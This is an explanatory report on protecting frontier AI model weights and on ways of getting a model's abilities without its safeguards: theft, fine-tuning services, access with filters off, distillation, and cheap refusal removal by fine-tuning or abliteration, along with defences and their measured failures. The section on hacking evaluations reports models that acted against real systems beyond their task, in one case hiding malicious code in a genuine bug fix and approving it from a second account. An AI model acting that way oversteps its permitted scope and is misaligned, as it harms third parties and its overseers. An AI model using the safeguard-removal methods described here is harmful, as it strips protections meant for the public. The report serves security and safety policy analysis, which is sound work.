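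Staff at cloud companies are harder to assign to a security level. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A technician at a cloud company may have physical access to the machines but no permission to see what is on them. The rule works for such people only if the security level covers the cloud company's premises as well as the developer's.

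Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it, including from people who run the machine. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with models.

RAND places industrial spies at SL3, so a competitor acting alone is no longer among those who could steal a model secured to that level, though a competitor backed by a government still is. Competitors deserve attention because they already have the chips and engineers that most thieves would have to find. But they may want research know-how instead of the weights, since a rival that learned how to train a better model might not need to steal one. RAND's companion study of this know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of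 it on.

A company can also be both a competitor and a host. Google, for example, develops its own leading models and sells access to Claude, so "competitor" doesn't describe a single level of access or skill. Having both roles is not evidence that Google would misuse its position, and it would have a great deal to lose if it did.

### Which thieves Anthropic's security covers

In May 2025, Anthropic described how it had put into effect the security part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of protections. The security measures were meant to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups making undifferentiated attacks. Nation-state attackers, other groups of similar ability and sophisticated insiders were out of scope.

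Anthropic had widened its exclusion of insiders that same month. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called the change a minor revision. Its February 2026 Risk Report defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as any who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, so an employee can qualify without unusual skill.

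The same report also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack. So Anthropic's standard covers most of the outsiders that RAND assigns to SL3 but omits the insiders best placed to take the weights. Under the rule, the standard's reference actors should include those insiders, along with capable states.

Within this scope, Anthropic's protections are substantial. The company said it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. A second person has to approve any employee's request for access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a file that large takes a long time to copy. At one megabyte per second,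 for instance, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives security staff that long to notice. In 2025 Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult.

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even its own standard. One argued that senior people at the cloud companies hosting Claude had the opportunity and motive to take the weights, and that Anthropic could exclude them from the standard by classing them as sophisticated insiders. Few readers of the policy would have guessed that the term covered people outside the company. The critic estimated that there were hundreds of such people, but acknowledged that there might be only tens, since outsiders didn't know who at the partner companies had authorised access.

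A member of Anthropic's staff replied that, as far as they knew, the company did meet the standard. They said the standard requires defences against people at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident. The critic accepted that permission to use weights differs from permission to copy them to new machines, but doubted that the defences would stop a partner's executives or data-centre managers.

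Outsiders have little evidence to settle that question. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by more than one person, audit logs and protection against insider threats, but it hasn't published enough to show how well these work.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, still leaves sophisticated insiders and states with new kinds of attack out of scope, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect against them. Anthropic's report lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to keeping ASL-3 security for an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos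 5, one of its strongest models at the time, and Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad.

### The levels Google recommends

Google recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds. It defines an intermediate level, SL2+, that adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These may include background checks, staff dedicated to insider risk, and exercises that imitate advanced attackers.

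| Capability threshold | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the groups that would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
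| Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (an exploratory threshold) | SL2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could advance faster towards more powerful models, but much of the speed would come from systems around the model |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities |

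Under the rule, these recommendations leave states among the reference actors at every threshold. At SL2+ and SL3, even states' standard operations are likely to succeed. At SL4, only their top-priority operations remain a threat, but a state might mount one to steal a model that could automate AI research. Google accepts this exposure for cyberattacks, arguing that the innovation lost to tighter security would outweigh the benefits. That argument depends on defenders adapting quickly enough after a theft and does not make theft less likely.

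Google follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures, which RAND offered as guidance and not as a compliance standard. Google can therefore replace a listed measure with a better one. However, outsiders cannot verify that Google meets a level by checking its security against the list, and have to rely on Google's judgement that its security would stop the relevant attackers.

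Independent estimates of developers' weight security are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still have copies of weights on their laptops. A company where this happened would fail one of RAND's basic conditions for SL2. If these estimates are roughly right, the reference actors include capable states for every leading developer, and also criminal groups and insiders for some companies. This fits Anthropic's statement about the industry.

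### Leaks, incidents and hidden thefts

By 2024 RAND knew of one definite leak of a leading AI model and a second, more debatable one. It cites March 2023 press reports about a Meta language model that had appeared online, and January 2024 reports about a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed.

In April 2026, an incident at Anthropic exposed its models but not their weights. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models indefinitely.

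None of these cases is a confirmed break-in by an outside attacker who copied a closed model's weights, but they still reveal ordinary weaknesses. The contractors got in through a supplier, one of the routes on RAND's list, and did not need a state's resources.

Public incidents are a much poorer guide to what states do. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Capable intruders often go undetected for years, so a company's weights could be stolen without its knowledge. A lack of publicly known thefts would therefore be fairly good evidence that amateurs had not been publishing stolen models, but weak evidence that no intelligence service had one.

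Theft may also cost a state less than the price of its tools suggests, because it can use the same unknown software flaws and trained staff against many targets. Adding an AI company to those targets costs much less than building the whole capability for one operation. RAND warns that its estimates probably understate the threat for reasons like this. RAND also assumes that the state is a foreign government working in secret. Protecting weights would be significantly harder for a developer whose own government is willing to use state power against companies at home.

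### Why theft may become more likely

RAND classes attackers by their money, skill and staff, and AI can now supply some of the skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes publicly available software that automates each step of a cyberattack, from finding a target to reaching its data. In the cases Anthropic observed, those using AI ranged from state services to lone individuals. If such tools let an amateur work like a professional, or a small gang like a large syndicate, the same security will stop fewer people. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

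*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three evaluations from that year in which Claude models, acting by themselves, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a configuration error at an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times and deliberately gave the model internet access. In ten runs, the model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, it hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change. RAND lists corrupting software that a company builds into its own products as one way to steal weights.

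This doesn't show that a model could steal another model's weights from a well-defended developer, because the challenge didn't involve stealing weights and the agent picked the wrong target. But models have kept improving. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model involved in most of those runs, did at least as well as its predecessor across the company's internal hacking tests.

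Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic already has Claude help review routine changes to its code, and a developer can use its newest model on its own defences before outsiders have access to it. In the August report, however, the company expects models' capabilities to improve faster than its defences mature. It also expects its growth to create weaknesses, because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and a thief needs to breach only one of those sites.

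Theft could also become more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways to get a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, it is verifying customers more strictly and trying to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. The company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and yields a real improvement in high-risk skills such as hacking. To make the transcripts less useful, Anthropic replaces much of the model's visible reasoning with shorter summaries. In its own tests, these measures clearly reduced what an imitator gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology, but the company says they are not yet highly robust.

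As these routes become harder to use, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The effect should vary with ability, because an amateur with a stronger motive still lacks the means to break into a data centre. A competitor with state support could switch from copying answers to stealing weights, while a lone customer would more likely look for an open-weight model. Stricter controls on customers could therefore reduce the number of people who misuse a model while making the most capable attackers more likely to go after the weights.

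Outsiders have even fewer options with an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2. They can't send it prompts, collect its answers or try jailbreaks on it, so they would have to break into Anthropic's systems or get help from someone inside to use it.

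## Fine-tuning services and other access that companies grant

Companies sell, lend or accidentally give outsiders some of what a thief would get by stealing the whole model: a way to retrain it, a version with its filters off, or enough answers to train an imitation. A danger threshold should cover anyone with such access, so the group it covers changes whenever a company opens or closes a service or exempts someone from its filters.

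### What a fine-tuning customer controls

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers use its fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a file of sample requests with the answers they want, picks a base model and a training method, and can adjust settings such as the number of passes through the examples. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours. The customer then receives a name for calling the altered model, which runs on OpenAI's machines.

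In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers from the customer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of grading answers, and training rewards the model for scoring well. Reinforcement fine-tuning could be more useful to an attacker who lacks expertise, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

The provider decides which models and methods to offer, and it can check a customer's data before training and the resulting model afterward. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud and describes its checks in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its release if harmful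 answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the limits.

None of the four categories is specific to biological weapons or hacking, the harms that matter most for danger thresholds. Microsoft also tells customers which category they failed and doesn't charge them for the failed job, which is fair to honest customers but also gives attackers free feedback.

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models too. In a thread on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a model trained on data that had passed before. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent the problem. Mistakes like this limit how strict a provider can be, since most of the customers it turns away will be harmless.

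### From open sale to invitation

Early fine-tuning services were easy to abuse. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recounts how Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues got past a much fuller set of defences on GPT-4. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such attacks, their method defeated data screening, added safety examples, tests of the finished model and filters on its answers.

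Both results concern old models and defences, but the problem they exposed remains, because training examples can look harmless to a filter and still change the model in a harmful way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested a more thorough check, in which an AI agent examined the training data and the model before and after training, then gave the job a risk score. Across more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the best version caught 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. Basic screening of the data caught none of these attacks.

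That is a large improvement, but a provider could not rely on it alone. If ten of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so staff would have to examine nearly 20 flagged jobs to find each attack. An attacker who could open new accounts and make three independent attempts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent.

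OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI did not cite misuse as a reason in its notice. In June, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning only for its GPT-4.1 family, which was well behind its strongest models. Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027.

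In May 2026, Microsoft introduced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 for invited customers only. The weaker, older o4-mini is open to customers generally, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The service pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit, so the pause does more to prevent surprise bills than to stop a well-funded attacker. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its own service on December 11, 2026, in favour of GPT-6.1 Sol.

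An ordinary new customer therefore cannot fine-tune OpenAI's strongest models through OpenAI, and needs an invitation from Microsoft even for GPT-5. OpenAI has good reason to leave anonymous fine-tuning customers out of its thresholds for the newest models, but it would have to include them again if it reopened the service. A company that offers fine-tuning only by invitation still has to consider the invited organisations, their employees, and anyone who takes over their accounts.

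### People who use models with the filters off

Some people, such as evaluators and contractors who stage attacks on a model, can use it without its filters and don't need to fine-tune it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

Trusted customers can also get a less restricted model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, but Fable 5, the public version, has broader filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop chemical or biological weapons.

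Companies can also remove filters by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed on August 14. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

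The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings. Anthropic had also relied on outside vendors to vet contractors. Many of them could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about, those who want to make known weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a vendor job, such as staging attacks on the models.

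After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

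The review is good evidence that contractors did not openly ask for weapons help on a large scale, but weaker evidence about a patient attacker, who can spread weapons work over many requests that look harmless individually. A review that flags individual transcripts could miss this pattern. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days partly because of this pattern.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with weapons would take repeated use over weeks. Mowshowitz is less confident, because a group might be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. Short conversations can also add up when one person has thousands of exchanges.

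For those eleven months, the weapons threshold should have covered anyone who could get hired by one of these vendors, because they needed no theft, fine-tuning or jailbreak to use the models without filters. Anthropic's February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low, and it now thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely. A company therefore needs to check who can actually use its models without filters, as well as whom it meant to exempt.

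Access exempt from filters can also spread to people the company never approved. The contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model without the biological filters, and Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate case in which criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that customer had been given reduced filters, the thieves would have had them too, without stealing the weights.

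### Training another model on the answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is often routine. OpenAI recommends it in its fine-tuning guide for making a small, cheap model perform like a larger one on a particular task. The distillation attacks Anthropic describes also involve getting around its controls, such as limits on which regions can use Claude.

A distiller gets a separate model, not the original weights. This model has learned some of the original's skills, usually in the subjects the distiller asked about. The distiller can keep it indefinitely and run it without the developer's filters. If they start from an open-weight model that someone has already altered never to refuse, they don't have to overcome refusals either.

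Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether harmless answers could teach a model a dangerous skill. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to make thousands of harmless organic chemicals, which gave the filters nothing obvious to block. They then used the answers to train a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B that never refuses requests, and tested it on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

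The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

g = (F − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the open model's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If the open model scored 1 before training and Claude scored 3, a score of 1.78 after training would give a g of 39%, which is roughly the result for Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest model tested closed about 25% of the gap. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or hurt performance, so most of the gain seems to have come from Claude.

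Such answers are hard to grade because one wrong solvent can ruin an otherwise convincing procedure. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore had another AI model compare each part of an answer with reference answers. This method matched human experts' preferences 88% of the time, compared with 75% for an older method that counted technical keywords, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. The 39% is best read as an improvement in written instructions, and nobody tested whether they would work in a laboratory.

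Training on answers about inorganic chemistry closed only 7% to 11% of the gap, while training on answers about making organic chemicals closed about 34% in the same comparison. A distiller therefore has to choose a subject and collect suitable answers, whereas a weight thief gets all the model's skills at once.

Safeguards only partly reduced the gain. Llama closed 50.9% of the gap when the researchers trained it on openly harmful answers and 33.7% when they trained it on harmless ones, so limiting the distiller to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. The researchers also tried a version of Claude with much stricter filters, which refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions and would be useless to many chemists. They still collected enough chemistry by asking it about everyday products to get about the same improvement as from an unguarded model.

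Better teachers improved the results further. Answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus brought the same Llama model 71.1% of the way to the level of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This improvement shows that a company can make an existing open-weight model more dangerous by releasing a better closed one.

The formula also shows roughly when distillation matters for a threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of T, the distilled model becomes dangerous when W + g(S − W) is at least T. Suppose the open model scores 40, the danger level is 60 and g is 39%. The closed model would have to score about 91 before distillation could make the open model dangerous, whereas a thief would have a dangerous model as soon as the closed model reached 60. The calculation assumes that g stays the same as models improve and that the scores form an even scale, and neither is certain. Still, it suggests that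 distillation becomes a serious concern later than theft, when the closed model is well past the threshold.

Anthropic's summaries of its models' reasoning would probably do little against the method Kaunismaa and colleagues used, because that method relied on ordinary final answers. As of July 15, 2026, Anthropic also summarised much of the text a model writes between uses of tools, but only for Fable 5. Hidden reasoning can also leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

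### Revocable access and permanent possession

| | Fine-tuning customer | Distiller | Weight thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model they can use | The original, altered through the service | A weaker imitation | The original, with any alterations they can make |
| Logging | The company can record training jobs and later use | The company can record the collection of answers, but not what happens next | None once the copy is outside |
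| Revocability | The company can close the account and withdraw the model | The company can stop the collection, but cannot recall the new model | None |
| Time available | Until the company notices or retires the model | Limited while collecting answers, unlimited afterwards | Unlimited, if they have hardware |
| Filters | Still apply to requests and answers, unless the company has exempted the customer | Apply only while collecting answers | None on the thief's machines |

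Filters can restrain fine-tuning customers, and warnings can alert staff to misuse, but only if the company has switched them on. Anthropic had not done so on its contractor platforms.

Companies do revoke access. In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A ban interrupts an attacker's work, and they may lose a fine-tuned model, though they can still open another account. A thief who fails to remove the refusals can keep trying. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that someone with the weights can continue training. They can also wait a year and apply a method that nobody knew about when they stole the model.

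Revoking a customer's access is weak protection if one answer is enough to cause harm, but much stronger protection against a long research project. Suppose a company has a 20% chance each week of noticing and removing a customer who is misusing its model. That customer has an 80% chance of finishing work that takes one week, but only about a 5% chance of finishing work that takes three months. A company can't cut off a thief who has the weights, however long the work takes.

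## What it costs to remove refusals by fine-tuning, and whether it can be prevented

A weight thief avoids the company's filters and monitoring but not the model's trained refusals. Removing those refusals costs far less than stealing the weights.

Refusals are easy to remove because of the order in which developers train a model. They first train it on trillions of words, which give it most of its knowledge. Refusal training comes later, is much smaller and leaves most of that knowledge in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that knowledge is hard to remove or change substantially once a model has learned it.

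Refusal may be a fairly simple mechanism. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work on 13 chat models in which refusals depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When researchers suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise behaved much as before. Researchers disagree about whether one pattern fully explains refusal, but the finding helps explain why a small change to the weights can have such a large effect.

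Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 40 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, 22 of which weakened the model's refusals within 200 training steps (updates to the weights, each usually based on a small batch of examples). A simple detector built from the original models' internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the fine-tuned models, so the information was still there, but it no longer led reliably to a refusal. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose and then publishes it may therefore release a version with weaker safeguards.

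### What removal costs

The cost was already low in 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which raised the share of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer from about 2% to almost 90%. A hundred examples raised it from under 1% to about 80% on a small Llama 2 chat model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on one graphics processor for less than $200. In their tests, the original model refused most harmful requests and the altered one refused about 1%. The altered model did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability.

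Those models are long out of date, but removing refusals is still cheap. Abliteration, the method Young studied, edits some of the weights directly instead of training the model on harmful answers. It needs a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tried refusal removal on 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The whole project took about 600 hours of processor time, or 25 hours per model on average. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to $75 per model, though the largest ones must have cost more.

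Most people who want an open-weight model without safeguards don't have to pay for fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download one. No altered copy of a stolen closed model exists yet, so the thief has to fine-tune it or find someone who can. But if a criminal group spends $1 million on stealing a model, another $200 for fine-tuning adds only 0.02% to the cost. Fine-tuning a very large model takes powerful hardware, but the thief needs most of it anyway to run the model. People who set a threshold on the assumption that a model will be stolen therefore have no good reason to assume that it will still refuse harmful requests.

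### The safety gap and the size of the model

If refusals only hide a model's knowledge, removing them should matter more for models with more knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software to test this and applied it to open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they asked each model open-ended harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another AI model judge whether it complied. For knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons and hacking. The questions are themselves harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers then multiplied the two results:

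E = a · c

Here, a is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right, and c is the share of harmful requests it complies with. E is a rough measure of how much dangerous help someone could get from the model. The safety gap is E after safeguards are removed minus E before.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, or after abliteration, they complied with as many as 95%. Accuracy on the knowledge test barely changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The gap between the original and modified models, calculated as compliance multiplied by accuracy, therefore grew with model size. If removing refusals raised compliance from 5% to 90% in both models, for example, the gap would be about 0.47 for the smallest and 0.72 for the largest.

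The real difference between the smallest and largest models is probably larger, because guessing alone scores 25% on questions with four options. The smallest model scores 30 points above chance and the largest scores 60, so the score above chance doubles, while the raw score rises by about half.

A developer that tested the models only with safeguards in place would have missed this growth. In those tests, E stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models whatever their size, because the larger models refused as reliably as the smaller ones. A threshold based on such tests would reflect what a customer could get without a jailbreak, but not the greater danger of each larger model being stolen.

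The measure could exaggerate the danger because it assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones. A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training. But the main result, that compliance changed greatly while knowledge stayed the same, doesn't depend on multiplying the scores.

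After fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the drop was smaller for larger models. Abliteration left answer quality about the same. An attacker who removes refusals crudely may therefore end up with a somewhat worse model, but the loss is avoidable.

### Current models without their refusals

In the newest comparison of this kind, *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) tested hacking. They compared two current Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with versions that someone else had abliterated and published. All four models attempted the same tasks from two benchmarks, one on exploiting known flaws in web applications and the other on producing an input that triggers a described flaw in software.

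| Model | Web application tasks (78) | Software flaw tasks (120) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without refusals, compared with the original | 3.85 percentage points lower | 1.67 points higher |
| GLM without refusals, compared with the original | No difference | 11.67 points higher (36 solved instead of 22) |

Only GLM's improvement was statistically significant, and it may not have come from removing refusals. An AI model reviewed excerpts from 650 runs of the original models and found no refusals, although the excerpts left out a good deal of text. If a model rarely refuses a task, removing its refusals can do little to improve its performance. In separate tests by model providers on the same 120 tasks, the original GLM scored higher, though those tests used different software and perhaps different versions of the models. These results suggest that removing refusals neither clearly damaged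 these models' hacking skills nor reliably improved them.

Young cites another test in which a model's willingness rose much more than its skill. Editing out the model's refusals raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Some leading open-weight models don't refuse in the first place. In July 2026, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the best at hacking of the open-weight models they had tested, but was far behind the leading closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with developing exploits and with offensive operations without refusing, so an attacker with no technical skill could get that help without fine-tuning.

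There is less evidence on weapons and terrorism, partly because researchers don't publish the most sensitive tests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) describes a pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse, which found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated open-weight models. That result shows whether the models comply, but not how useful their answers would be.

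Newer refusal training is only sometimes harder to remove. Young tested five pairs of older and newer models, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, giving each removal method the same limited search budget and then asking the edited models 972 harmful questions. The newer model refused anywhere from 26 percentage points less often to 37 points more often than the older one, depending on the pair and the method. Even when a newer model resists one method better, an attacker can try another or search for longer.

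### Hiding, deleting and never teaching

Refusal training only hides an ability. A developer can also try to delete the ability after training, which researchers call unlearning, or filter the training data so that the model never acquires it.

A model that refuses to use a harmful ability can look the same from the outside as one that never learned it, since neither gives a harmful answer. In the first case, an attacker who fine-tunes the model only needs to stop the refusals, and examples from almost any harmful subject may be enough. In the second, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes a large amount of good material. An attempt to delete an ability can leave the model anywhere between these two cases. If a handful of examples restores far more skill than they could teach, most of the skill was still in the weights.

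A developer has the best claim to credit for a low test score if it never trained the model on the subject, because someone who steals the weights then faces much the same limit as a customer. If the developer instead removed the knowledge after training, and fine-tuning on a few examples can restore it, the developer should get no more credit than for training the model to refuse.

### Training that makes refusals harder to remove

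Researchers have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning, and *A Few Steps Further* surveys 15 defences of this kind. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, for example by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for still refusing afterwards. Others are meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a model that complies but is too incapable to be useful.

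All of them rely on the developer guessing the attacker's methods before releasing the model. The attacker can then study the finished defence and choose how long to train. To see how much this matters, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, and repeated the attack at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.

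Defended models ended all 72 runs more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

One defence held on one model, an older system called Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defence had already cut that model's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425, a large loss for a commercial product. On Qwen3, the same defence came closer to the intended trap. Harmfulness rose to 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from guessing. An attacker would have little use for that model, although they could return to their original copy and try a different method.

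Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best, while developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is understandable, because developers tend to test their defences against the attacks they had in mind when designing them.

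Attackers don't have to fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two prominent defences against methods that involve no further training. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its refusals survive them, and SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. One of these methods, abliteration, was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three sets of harmful requests. It produced harmful answers 85% to 97% of the time when the model was unprotected, 73% to 96% with SEAM, and 26% to 62% with TAR.

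These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they count a success if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model gave a harmful answer. But when Kuo and colleagues used a small trial to pick ten versions in advance, the attack kept about 85% of its full success rate on average. They also developed a fix that can be added to either defence. It reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%, which would not stop an attacker who can keep trying on their own machine.

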